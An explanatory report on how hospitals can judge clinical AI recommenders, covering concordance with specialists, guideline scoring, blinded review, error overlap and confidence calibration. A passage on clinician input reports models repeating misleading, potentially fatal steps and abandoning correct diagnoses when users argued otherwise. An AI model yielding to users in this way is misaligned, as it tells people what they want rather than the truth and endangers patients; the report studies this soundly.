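| | Specialists' 10 errors are all in agreed cases | Specialists' 10 errors are all in disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Only the recommender right | 0 | 10 |
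| Only the specialists right | 20 | 10 |
| **Recommender right in total** | **70** | **90** |

With 80% concordance, the recommender could therefore be as accurate as the specialists or make three times as many errors. A rival product with 75% concordance could have an accuracy anywhere from 65% to 85%, so nobody could tell from these figures which product was better.

Low concordance is more informative. If it is 45% and the specialists are still right 90% of the time, the recommender's accuracy lies between 35% and 55%, so it is wrong for at least 45 patients in 100. The reply is therefore half right, because comparison with a good board can identify a poor recommender, but it can't rank two decent ones or show that a recommender with 80% concordance is better than the board.

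With more than two options, the recommender and the specialists can disagree and both be wrong. If c + e is at least 1, the limits are the same as with two options, but the recommender reaches the upper limit only if it is right in every disagreement where the specialists are wrong. If c + e is below 1, the lower limit is zero instead of 1 − c − e.

If several options are acceptable for the same patient, the recommender can differ from a board that is right and still be right itself. At 45% concordance it could be right for every patient, so the upper limit of 55% on its accuracy no longer holds. The lower limit of 35% still holds because it counts only cases in which both sides gave the same right answer.

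In the Danish pilot, if the oncologists were right for 90% of the patients and each patient had only one right treatment, a concordance of 30% would put Watson's accuracy between 20% and 40%. Counting the "somewhat similar" proposals as matches would raise this to between 50% and 70%. But the 90% assumes that the Danes were right about which trials to believe, which was in dispute. To estimate the specialists' error rate, e, without that assumption, someone has to score their decisions against an independent standard.

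### Scoring both sides against a guideline

Krollmann and colleagues did this at University Hospital Brandenburg in Germany. They looked at what treatment should follow surgery in 30 patients, ten each with pancreatic, gastric and colorectal cancer, whose operations were intended to cure or possibly cure them. An experienced surgical oncologist wrote down what the guidelines recommended for each patient. GPT-5.4, which had the guideline documents but no web access, answered each case three times on different days, and its majority answer counted as its recommendation. A surgical oncologist then compared this with the German guideline recommendation without seeing the board's decision.

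The model followed the guidelines fully in 21 of the 30 cases, and so did the board.

| | Board followed the guidelines | Board deviated |
|---|---|---|
| **Model followed the guidelines** | 17 | 4 |
| **Model deviated** | 4 | 5 |

Measured against the guidelines, the board did no better than the model. If e were 70%, the board's verdict on any recommender would be much weaker evidence than in the example above, where e was 90%. But Krollmann and colleagues warn against treating every deviation as a mistake. A board may depart from a guideline because the patient is frail, has another disease or could not manage the treatment, and the written case summary may leave out the reason. Nobody reviewed the board's nine deviations to find out which were justified.

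The deviations also tended to fall in the same cases. The model deviated in 5 of the 9 cases where the board did (56%), and in 4 of the other 21 (19%). With so few patients, this could still be chance (P = 0.08 by Fisher's exact test). The pattern is clearer for major deviations, in which the main treatment differed and not just a detail such as its duration. Four of the model's five major deviations were in cases where the board had also deviated. If this holds in larger studies, the model's second opinion will be least independent in the cases where specialists most need one.

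The model followed the guidelines least often in colorectal cancer, in 5 of 10 cases, compared with 8 of 10 for each of the other cancers. It followed them in all 10 cases of stage I disease, 5 of 10 in stage II, 6 of 8 in stage III and neither of the 2 in stage IV. Krollmann and colleagues think colorectal cancer is harder because its guideline has more branches. Treatment depends on molecular markers, several risk features and whether the tumor is in the colon or the rectum, and in some situations the guideline allows either chemotherapy or surveillance.

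To find the direction of error, the study examined all 90 individual answers rather than the 30 majority answers. Of these 90, 23 deviated from the German guidelines, 9 in minor ways and 14 in major ones. Six of the major deviations were towards overtreatment, six were towards undertreatment, and in two the model gave no definite answer. These numbers are too small to show whether the model errs more often in one direction. Each patient contributed three answers, so the six overtreatment errors could come from as few as two patients, and so could the six undertreatment errors. Even if all twelve were independent, the 95% interval for the share that were overtreatment would run from 25% to 75%, so the model could be three times as likely to err towards overtreatment as towards undertreatment, or the reverse.

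Judging by a guideline also favors a recommender built from it. Han and colleagues tested a breast cancer system from the Chinese Society of Clinical Oncology, whose recommendations draw on the society's guidelines. They scored the system and 27 physicians on 531 cases against recommendations that three experts made using those guidelines. Two of the experts had helped draft them. The system conformed in 97.5% of decisions and the physicians in 80.0%. This is good evidence that the software applies the guidelines consistently, but much weaker evidence that its treatment was better when a physician chose something else. Han and colleagues note that junior doctors often stick closely to guidelines because they lack the experience to depart from them.

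### Blinded review of the disagreements

A better procedure is to give the disagreements to specialists who don't know which side proposed which treatment. These reviewers can consider the patient's circumstances, which a guideline may not cover, without favoring their colleagues or the software.

The panel can find out which side is more accurate by reviewing only the cases where they disagree. When both sides make the same recommendation, they are right or wrong together, so those cases don't change the difference between their scores. Suppose they differ in 20 of 100 cases, and the panel finds the recommender right in 12 and the specialists right in 8. The recommender is then four percentage points more accurate across the 100 cases, whatever happened in the other 80. To learn how accurate either side is, the panel also has to review some of the cases where they agreed. But 12 out of 20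 is weak evidence that the recommender is better, because the 95% interval runs from 39% to 78%. A hospital may need to collect disagreements for many months before it can say much about a single case type.

Even with the names removed, reviewers can easily tell a language model's tidy paragraph from a surgeon's two-line note, so blinding them requires rewriting both recommendations in the same format and presenting them in random order. The reviewers should see only what was known when the decision was made. Each should score both recommendations before the group discusses them, because a confident reviewer can sway the others into agreeing.

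If the scoring form only lets reviewers choose the better recommendation, they have to pick one even when both would have been fine or both dangerous. It is more useful for them to rate each recommendation separately as acceptable or not, and to note whether it was too intensive, not intensive enough or simply different. Reviewers should not work for the vendor or have sat on the board whose decisions they are judging.

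Two studies from Lima, Peru, show how much these details vary in practice. Both tested OneChoice, a program from the US company Arkstone that recommends antibiotics based on laboratory results. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-based clinical decision support recommendations with infectious disease specialists* (Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues, 2026) covers bloodstream infections. In it, 94 physicians made 366 evaluations of real cases, and their choice matched the program's top recommendation in 273 (74.6%). Kappa was 0.78 for infectious disease specialists and 0.61 for other physicians.

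The higher kappa for specialists is mildly encouraging. If specialists choose antibiotics better than other doctors, a program that agrees with them more often probably reflects some of their knowledge. But it could also reflect their habits, and the pattern is not universal, since Watson agreed more closely with juniors.

The review of the 93 disagreements adds little to this. Two of the article's own authors, Juan Carlos Gómez de la Torre and Carlos Chavez-Lencinas, judged the disagreements, and a third author settled the cases on which they differed. The article describes no blinding. The reviewers favored OneChoice in 92.5% of the disagreements and accepted both answers in the rest, so they found no case in which only the physician was right. This may be partly because none of their five categories covered an error by the program alone. Four described a physician's error, such as the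 wrong antibiotic or an unnecessarily broad one, and the fifth covered disagreements attributable to both sides.

Arkstone's involvement is another reason for caution. Arkstone (2024) announced a study of OneChoice in bloodstream infections with Laboratorio Roe, the Lima laboratory where Gómez de la Torre works. *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning*, by Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues, also lists an Arkstone affiliation for Gómez de la Torre. The main text of the bloodstream article does not name a funder.

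The second study, on urinary infections, has a better design. In *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists*, by Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues (2026), 194 physicians made 224 evaluations of 42 written cases. Each case included the bacteria grown from the patient's urine and the list of antibiotics that would work against them. A match required the same drug, dose, interval and duration. Physicians matched the program's first choice in 114 evaluations (50.9%). Infectious disease specialists matched it in 65.7% of their evaluations, and other physicians in 44.2%.

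An external panel, blinded to the source of each recommendation, preferred OneChoice in 102 of the 110 disagreements and the physician in 8. When the physician was an infectious disease specialist, the panel preferred OneChoice in 22 of 24. Gómez de la Torre and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that OneChoice is better overall, because nobody reviewed the 114 evaluations in which the two sides agreed. Reviewing those could not change which side ranked higher, since both had given the same answers, but it could reveal any number of shared mistakes.

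The panel is a more serious worry. Its members had already judged the same written cases in a separate study involving the language models GPT-4 and Gemini. This seems to be the study in which OneChoice agreed with an expert panel more often than the language models did. If so, the panel already tended to agree with OneChoice, and a physician who disagreed with the program would usually disagree with the panel too. The 110 disagreements also came from at most 42 cases, so they are not independent, but the published interval for the panel's preference, 86% to 96%, treats them as if they were. Four of the eight authors have Arkstone e-mail addresses, and this article's main text names no funder either. Even so, a margin of 102 to 8 is hard to explain by bias alone. The program probably chooses better than these physicians when they all have the same laboratory results on paper. The study did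 not test whether patients would recover sooner.

### The urgent care study

In the best-known study of this kind, reviewers could see which recommendations came from the software. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 video visits to an urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system, and the company K Health. Before each visit, K Health's software questioned the patient by chat, read the medical record, and proposed diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The physician then saw the patient by video and made the final decision. The study excluded 133 visits in which the software's confidence was too low for it to give its full advice.

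The software's and physicians' recommendations matched on every element in 262 visits (56.8%). Reviewers scored all 199 visits where they differed and a random 85 of the matching visits, weighted to represent all 262. They rated the software's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. The software scored higher in 20.8% of visits and the physician in 11.3%, and the rest were tied.

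K Health funded the study, and its employees took part in the scoring. The reviewers were four physicians with at least ten years of experience. They read the patient's answers in the chat, a transcript of the video visit, and both sets of recommendations, and spent about 20 minutes on each case. They didn't know who the patient or physician was, but they knew which recommendations were the software's because the two sets came in different formats.

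That could easily change the result here. The software scored higher in about 96 of the 461 weighted visits and the physician in about 52. If knowing the source had led reviewers to favor the software in 22 visits where they would otherwise have favored the physician, fewer than one visit in twenty, the true result would be a draw. Many of the judgments were close enough for this to happen. In 114 of the 199 disagreements, the first two reviewers' scores for the software or the physician were at least two steps apart on a four-step scale, and a third reviewer had to join them. The reported kappa of 0.756 between reviewers is based on their final scores, which in these cases they gave after discussing the patient, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

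Some features of the study worked against the software. It made its recommendations before the video visit, while the reviewers also read what patients said during the visit. Patients sometimes changed their story, and only the physician could respond to this. On the other hand, the reviewers' definition of an optimal recommendation included following the guidelines, and K Health had written guideline rules into the software. The physicians could also scroll down to see the software's suggestions, and nobody knows how often they did, so some of the agreement may come from physicians taking its advice.

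The results also varied widely by case type, which the overall result does not show. For urinary symptoms, the software scored higher in 40.8% of visits and the physician in 9.2%. For vaginal symptoms, each scored higher in 14.4%. For respiratory symptoms, the difference was small, with the software higher in 15.9% and the physician in 11.7%.

The reviewers gave reasons for their scores in 111 cases where the software and the physician scored differently and at least one was inadequate or potentially harmful. The software did better in 71 of these, most often because the physician had skipped a test, treated without good grounds, or departed from a guideline, for example by prescribing antibiotics for a virus. The physician did better in the other 40, in some because the software had sent healthy young patients with COVID-19 to the emergency department, and in others because it had failed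 to refer a patient who needed to be seen in person.

Combining the scores for agreed and disagreed visits also gives a rough check on whether the software and the physicians err on the same visits. Both gave inadequate or potentially harmful recommendations in 5.4% of visits, compared with about 2.9% expected if their poor recommendations were unrelated. Part of the excess may come from strict reviewers who marked both down. But both probably also do poorly on hard cases, as seems to have happened in Brandenburg, and comparing the software with the physician will then miss some of the software's errors.

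### Choosing a reference standard

A hospital will usually have to combine standards, because each one fails in a different place.

The board's decision takes no extra work to obtain and may reflect things that nobody wrote down, such as how frail the patient looked. Comparing a recommender with it is enough to show where the two disagree, and to reject a recommender that disagrees very often in cases with only one acceptable treatment. The comparison can't show that the recommender was right and the board wrong.

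A guideline can show which side was right, and it applies equally to the recommender and the specialists. It works best when it allows only one treatment and the record contains everything the choice depends on. For instance, no panel is needed to judge a recommendation that ignores a known drug allergy. But a guideline that leaves open the choice between chemotherapy and surveillance can't settle a disagreement about it, and many of the disagreements in Brandenburg were over choices the guideline left open. If the recommender was built from the same guideline, a good score mainly shows that it has learned the guideline.

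Those open cases are the ones to send to a blinded panel. This takes a lot of physicians' time. The urgent care study collected 684 reviews at about 20 minutes each, or nearly 230 hours, for fairly simple complaints. A hospital that can review only some of its open cases should start with the disagreements in which a mistake would do the most harm, and report them separately because they won't be typical of the rest. The panel's answer is still an opinion, so if every specialist believes in a treatment that doesn't work, the panel will approve it whether the recommender or a specialist proposed it.

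Only patients' outcomes can expose that kind of mistake. No patient receives both treatments, so the comparison has to be between similar groups of patients, preferably formed by randomly assigning which recommendation each patient's doctor follows. Otherwise the recommender may look better only because doctors accepted its advice for healthier patients. A randomized trial is ethical only where informed specialists could accept either option. A trial of antibiotics for urinary infections could show within weeks which side's choices worked, but a trial of chemotherapy after cancer surgery would take years, and by then the guidelines, drugs and software would probably all have changed.

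## Deciding how much weight a recommendation gets in a single case

A hospital that has adjudicated enough cases knows roughly how often its recommender is right for each type of case. But the clinician needs to know how likely this recommendation is to be right for this patient, given whether it matches the option the clinician had already chosen.

Take a choice between two options, only one of which is right. The clinician is right with probability h and the recommender with probability r. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the recommender errs equally often whether or not the clinician has erred. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the odds that it is the recommender are

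r(1 − h) : h(1 − r)

Suppose, for illustration, that h and the recommender's accuracy over all patients are both 0.80. The odds are then even, at 0.16 to 0.16, and the clinician would do as well by tossing a coin.

But the pooled 0.80 may hide two case types. Say five patients in seven are of type A, where r is 0.90, and two in seven are of type B, where r is 0.55. For 700 patients this gives:

| | Type A | Type B | All |
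|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Disagreements | 130 | 94 | 224 |
| Recommender right when they disagree | 90 (69%) | 22 (23%) | 112 (50%) |
| Agreements | 370 | 106 | 476 |
| Shared answer right when they agree | 360 (97%) | 88 (83%) | 448 (94%) |

The pooled figure of 50% is correct for the 224 disagreements as a whole but wrong for each type. A clinician who always keeps their own answer or always follows the recommender is right for 560 patients. The same clinician would be right for 610 by following the recommender in type A disagreements and overruling it in type B.

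The pooled figure is also misleading when the clinician and the software agree. Across all cases, the chance that both are wrong when they agree is 6%, but in type B it is 17%, only slightly below the 20% chance that the clinician alone is wrong. Agreement from the software in type B is therefore little reason to skip a further check.

If wrongly following the recommender does as much harm as wrongly ignoring it, the clinician should follow it whenever it is more accurate than they are for that case type. If wrongly following it does three times the harm, the odds in its favor must be better than 3 to 1. In type A they are 9 to 4, so the clinician should then keep their own answer.

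### Choosing the values of h and r

The value of r has to come from enough adjudicated cases. A recommender that was right in 18 of 20 cases has a 95% interval from 70% to 97%, which includes the clinician's 80%. If it was right in 90 of 100, the interval is 83% to 94%, which is entirely above 80%, so the argument for following it is much stronger.

The value of h depends on both the clinician and the case. A specialist who is right in 95% of type A cases should expect the recommender to be right in only 32% of their disagreements, so this specialist may be right to overrule advice that a generalist should follow. For any clinician, h is lower in cases they find baffling. Clinicians should therefore benefit from knowing when they are likely to be wrong. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analyzed 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions.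 Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy improved more with AI. This is an association, but it is consistent with the odds.

The content of the recommendation also matters, because a system can be reliable for some recommendations and unreliable for others. Radiologists seem to take this into account. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists. The radiologists agreed with the software in 97% of the cases where it found no clot and in 84% of those where it found one. These rates alone don't establish whether they gave each output the right weight.

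With more than two options, a disagreement leaves the odds between the recommender and the clinician unchanged, but both can be wrong in different ways. If type B had four wrong answers, all equally likely to be chosen, a disagreement would leave a 20% chance that the recommender is right, a 67% chance that the clinician is, and a 13% chance that neither is. When they agree, the chance that they are right would rise from 83% to 95%, because two independent mistakes would seldom coincide.

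### When the errors are not independent

In practice, a clinician and a recommender are sometimes wrong on the same case. Both may follow the same outdated guideline or work from the same medication list with a drug missing, and some cases are hard for everybody.

Let b be the share of cases in which both are wrong. The recommender alone is right in 1 − h − b of cases, and the clinician alone in 1 − r − b. The difference is r − h, which doesn't depend on b. Shared errors therefore never change which side to favor in a disagreement between two options, but they do make agreement less reassuring. In type A, independence implies that both are wrong in 2% of cases. If the real figure is 6%, the shared answer is right 93% of the time instead of 97%, and 30 of the 500 patients, instead of 10, get a wrong answer that both sides endorsed.

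In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misdiagnosed 4 of 40 real cases, and most of the senior physicians and most of the intermediate ones got the same 4 wrong. Most of the senior physicians were wrong in 17 cases, so if their errors were independent of the model's, we would expect fewer than two shared errors. The model was right in all 13 cases where it differed from the senior group. These physicians had much to gain from the model, but as a group they would not have caught any of its mistakes.

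*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that each hospital, before adopting a language model, measure how often the model and its clinicians are wrong on the same cases. Clinicians record their answers unaided, the model answers the same cases, and reviewers score both. In the paper's hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. In the audit, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

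They suggest rejecting a model whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected number, with the confidence interval clear of the threshold. They calculate that a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000, so few hospitals could apply this rule. A hospital can more realistically assume that some errors overlap and give agreement less weight accordingly. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) offers some reassurance. Amoei and colleagues report that, across its 2,133 written cases, physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than one model's errors differed from another's.

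Clinicians who adjust the odds of a disease with each piece of evidence can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient's odds of having a disease are 1 to 8, and a blood test result raises them fourfold, to 1 to 2. The recommender then flags the disease based only on that same result. A clinician who treats the flag as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 2 to 1, which may be enough to start treatment.

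In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, professional radiologists mistakenly treated AI predictions as independent of what they already knew, and so counted shared information twice. They also gave the predictions too little weight, and on average the AI did not improve their performance. An August 2026 version by Agarwal and colleagues reports the same result. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model the effects of this double counting. In the model, advice helps if the clinician and software share little information. With moderate overlap, weak software makes the clinician worse, and it is best to withhold it until it improves. With high overlap, either the clinician or the software should decide alone. The model assumes that people ignore the overlap completely,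 so it probably overstates the harm for a clinician who checks what information the software was given.

### Telling the model what the clinician thinks

A clinician who types an opinion into a language model can make its recommendation less independent of their own judgment. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published case records from the New England Journal of Medicine. They tested 8 models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before it answered. Each configuration answered each case 20 times under three conditions: with the case alone, with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and with a list that omitted the correct diagnosis and proposed steps an inexperienced doctor might take. The researchers instructed the models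 to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

The misleading list lowered the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The expert's list raised the share by 20.4 points on average, but that list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve by copying it.

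The effect on recommended actions is more worrying. Of the misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one of its 20 runs, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%. Keeping only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs cut the average for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps. Adding a sentence in which the clinician admitted uncertainty recovered most of the lost diagnoses in the three models tested, but it did not reliably stop the most dangerous recommendations.

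The models also differed in how they responded to an argument. GPT-4o changed a wrong diagnosis every time a clinician argued for the right one, but it also changed a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, so its agreement after an argument is almost no evidence that the clinician is right. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 changed a wrong answer in about 27% of cases and a right one in about 6%. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence, although they usually kept a wrong answer even when the clinician argued for the right one.

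Lopez and colleagues wrote the clinicians' input for these cases themselves and did not measure what doctors did with the answers. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a smaller trial with real clinicians, had results in the same direction. It compared workflows in which the model answered before or after the clinician. In a later analysis of 58 cases, which Amoei and colleagues cite, the model reproduced every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician and 3% of the time when it answered before.

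Suppose that, for type A, a model given the clinician's answer repeats it half the time and otherwise answers independently. A shared answer is then right 87% of the time instead of 97%. When the two disagree, the odds are still 9 to 4 in the model's favor, but they disagree half as often, so the model corrects the clinician in 45 of the 500 patients instead of 90. The clinician should therefore write down an answer, ask the model without revealing that answer, and then compare the two.

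### A policy for each case type

A hospital can work out the odds in advance and set one of four policies for each type of case, since nobody will do so at the bedside.

| Policy | Accuracy that supports it | Stakes that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Act on it by default, unless the clinician has a specific reason not to | r is above h, and so is the lower end of its interval | Mistakes are minor or easy to reverse |
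| Use it as a second reader, after the clinician has decided | r is close to h, and many of the errors are not shared | Mistakes are serious enough to justify a third opinion |
| Use it for information only, such as a list of options to consider | r is below h or unknown | The clinician can check the content before anyone acts on it |
| Switch it off | r is far below h, or the errors overlap so much that agreement adds nothing | Mistakes are serious and hard to notice |

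A second reader is useful only if someone resolves the disagreements. Amoei and colleagues would send them to an independent second clinician. If that clinician is also right 80% of the time, reviewing the 130 disagreements in type A would give 104 right answers, compared with 90 under the default policy. In type B, 94 reviews would add only about three right answers to the first clinician's 72. A third opinion helps most where the odds are close to even, so the table lists it only for cases where r is near h.

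Those gains assume that the two clinicians err independently, but they won't. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Majority voting raised this to 70.5%, but would have raised it to 75.6% if their errors had been independent.

Radiology researchers tend to favor giving each case to either a human or the AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists stop misweighting the AI, the best design rarely gives a case to a human with AI assistance. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the study, has since proposed that AI read the cases where it is confident and that clinicians read the rest, seeing AI assistance only when they are unsure, according to the *Third annual transplant AI symposium* report. He and Eric Topol also called for clearly separated roles in an editorial described in Applied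 Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025).

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to treating advice as something a clinician either accepts or rejects. Clinicians often adopt part of a recommendation, and even a wrong one may prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient. This is a fair criticism of the two-option calculation, which leaves out such help. It is also the best argument for the information-only policy, provided the clinician treats the output as a list of ideas and not as a vote.

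A policy can depend only on what the clinician knows beforehand. In *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer*, the software outperformed human examiners at every center except Monza and Cagliari, and for every kind of tumor except serous borderline tumors. Those two centers could reasonably adopt a different policy. But no center could switch the software off for serous borderline tumors, because the examiner doesn't yet know which patients have one.

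### Whether people use such knowledge

The most direct tests of this predate current systems and used crowd workers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had workers judge whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16, and declining advice cost nothing. Workers could learn where Marvin failed only from the results. When Marvin erred only on one simple kind of object, such as small circles, they gradually learned to decline its advice there. When Marvin was wrong 85% of the time for those objects and 15% of the time for all others, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50%.

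Clinical recommenders resemble the second Marvin because they make some mistakes in every type of case. But the result may exaggerate the difficulty. At those payoffs, accepting advice that is right 85% of the time earns only one cent on average, so the workers had little reason to learn when to accept it. Clinicians have more reason to learn this, but they usually get slower feedback, and often none.

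In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 workers to detect fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. The workers had no AI, AI advice, or AI advice with a warning of how often the AI was right for that kind of item. The AI was right for 95% of ordinary items, but for only 40% of items in one weak group and 20% in another. Compared with no AI, advice with warnings significantly raised accuracy for reviews and birds but not for satellite images. Compared with advice alone, it did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any task.

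The AI often confused two species of woodpecker, and people who saw only its answers did worse on those birds than people with no AI. The warning removed that harm because people could tell the birds apart once they looked. With the reviews, warnings did not help in the groups where the AI was weak, since people had no better way to spot a fake. Where the AI was right only 20% of the time, they could have been right 80% of the time by reversing its answer, but evidently few did. Telling clinicians where a recommender fails will probably help most when they can work out the answer themselves, and a warning should include what to do as well as how often the system is wrong.

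The clinical evidence is less direct. Radiologists in *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) saw examples chosen to explain how a program detects collapsed lungs, and then correctly predicted its output in 6 of 8 trials on average. But predicting a program's output is easier than knowing when that output is wrong. General training seems insufficient, since Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians despite 20 hours of instruction in AI. Building the policy into the software, so that it hides or labels its output by case type, therefore seems safer than expecting clinicians to remember a table.

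Such labels need replacing when the software changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) warns that an update can make a system more accurate but its users' decisions worse, because the system starts to fail on cases where they had learned to trust it.

### Patients who fit two case types, or none

A patient with recurrent disease may also be frail. If the hospital has enough adjudicated cases of frail patients with recurrence, it should use the recommender's accuracy in those cases. Usually it won't have enough, and the lower of the separate accuracy figures for recurrence and frailty can still be too high for patients with both. Suppose the recommender is right for 80% of patients with neither feature, 70% of those with recurrence only, and 60% of those with frailty only. If each feature lowers the odds of a right answer by the same factor whether or not the other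 is present, the recommender is right for about 47% of patients with both.

When a case fits two types with different policies, the clinician should apply the more cautious one. When both features are known weaknesses, it makes sense to be one step more cautious still, for example by moving from second reader to information only. The hospital should write these rules down in advance, or clinicians will be tempted to pick whichever type supports the answer they already prefer.

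When a patient fits no case type, the clinician should ask the question that *From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends for any clinical AI tool: "Were patients like mine studied?" If they weren't, r is unknown, and the pooled accuracy can't replace it because it describes other patients. The clinician should then treat the recommendation as information only, or ignore it if a mistake would be serious and there is no way to check it. The clinician should record the case, their own answer and the recommender's, so that the hospital can define a new case type if more such patients arrive.

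## Using confidence scores, repeated queries and second models to flag doubtful output

A policy for each case type treats all patients of that type alike. If the recommender is right for 90% of them, the clinician still can't tell which patients make up the other 10%. Several automatic signals may help identify them: the system's confidence, the number of options it leaves open, problems in the patient's data, changes in the answer when someone repeats the query, and disagreement with a second model.

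Recall and precision can be measured for a signal that flags doubtful output, as well as for the recommender itself. Recall is the share of wrong recommendations that the signal flags, and precision is the share of flagged recommendations that are wrong. Flagging every case catches every error but saves the clinician no work, while flagging only the most obvious error may avoid false alarms but misses the other errors.

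### Confidence scores and thresholds

A predictor usually calculates a probability for each option, which can serve as a confidence score. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for the next piece of text, and companies don't always release them. The user can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or run the query many times and count how often each answer comes up.

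A hospital can use adjudicated cases to set an abstention threshold for any of these scores. For each possible threshold, it counts how many cases the system would still answer and how often those answers would be right. A higher threshold normally means fewer but more accurate answers. If the score is well calibrated, the hospital can also calculate the threshold from the relative harm of a wrong recommendation and no recommendation. For example, if a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as no recommendation, showing one is worthwhile only if its chance of being wrong is below one in ten, so the threshold is 90%.

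Most language models state too much confidence for their confidence scores to flag doubtful output reliably. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then replaced the right answer to each question with an option for insufficient information, which became the only sensible choice. The last two columns show the results after that change.

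| Model | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its average confidence fell to 69.1% when the right answer was removed. Withholding answers with confidence below 80% would have stopped 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. A hospital can therefore still use confidence scores to filter answers from a model that seldom abstains by itself. However, the same threshold would probably withhold many right answers too, because GPT-5's average confidence on the ordinary questions was only 81%.

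Overconfidence can be partly corrected. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that answer questions about medical images. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points, and larger models did no better. The study then applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the observed rate of correct answers. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 60% of the time, their new score is about 60%. For the mid-sized models, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on open-ended questions fell from about 42 points to 4.

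Any hospital with enough adjudicated cases can make this correction, but it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. A wrong answer that scored higher than a right one will still do so afterwards, and a hospital that withholds the least confident fifth of answers will withhold the same ones as before.

Flagging depends on discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Researchers call this the AUROC, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

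Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, retrained two small models to state more useful confidence. For each training question about an image, they ran the model ten times and used the share of correct answers as its target confidence. They did the same with a black image or altered answer options, so that the model would state lower confidence when these changes made it less accurate. Additional training terms discouraged extreme confidence without good reason and kept the answers close to the original model's.

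The table shows the results for MedGemma-4B on three sets of questions, from easiest to hardest. The model was trained only on questions like those in the first set. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Questions | Accuracy after training | Calibration error, before and after | Discrimination, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 80.5% | 0.146, 0.184 | 0.628, 0.926 |
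| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445, 0.097 | 0.533, 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.656, 0.184 | 0.486, 0.514 |

On the easiest questions, calibration got slightly worse while discrimination became excellent. With a threshold of 6 on the ten-point confidence scale, the model answered about 74 of every 100 questions and got 71 right. Of the 26 it withheld, roughly 10 would have been right and 16 wrong. A lower threshold of 3 flagged 10.6% of answers. Of those, 91.5% were wrong, and these wrong answers made up half of all errors. At the same threshold, the original model flagged one answer in a thousand.

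On the hardest questions, the retrained model made fewer wrong recommendations because it answered less often, not because it got better at choosing when to answer. At the threshold of 6, wrong recommendations fell from 76 per 100 questions to 25, but discrimination between right and wrong answers was still at chance. At 23% accuracy, the 25 wrong answers would have come with only about 8 right ones, so a clinician who trusted every answer that passed the threshold would have been wrong about three times out of four.

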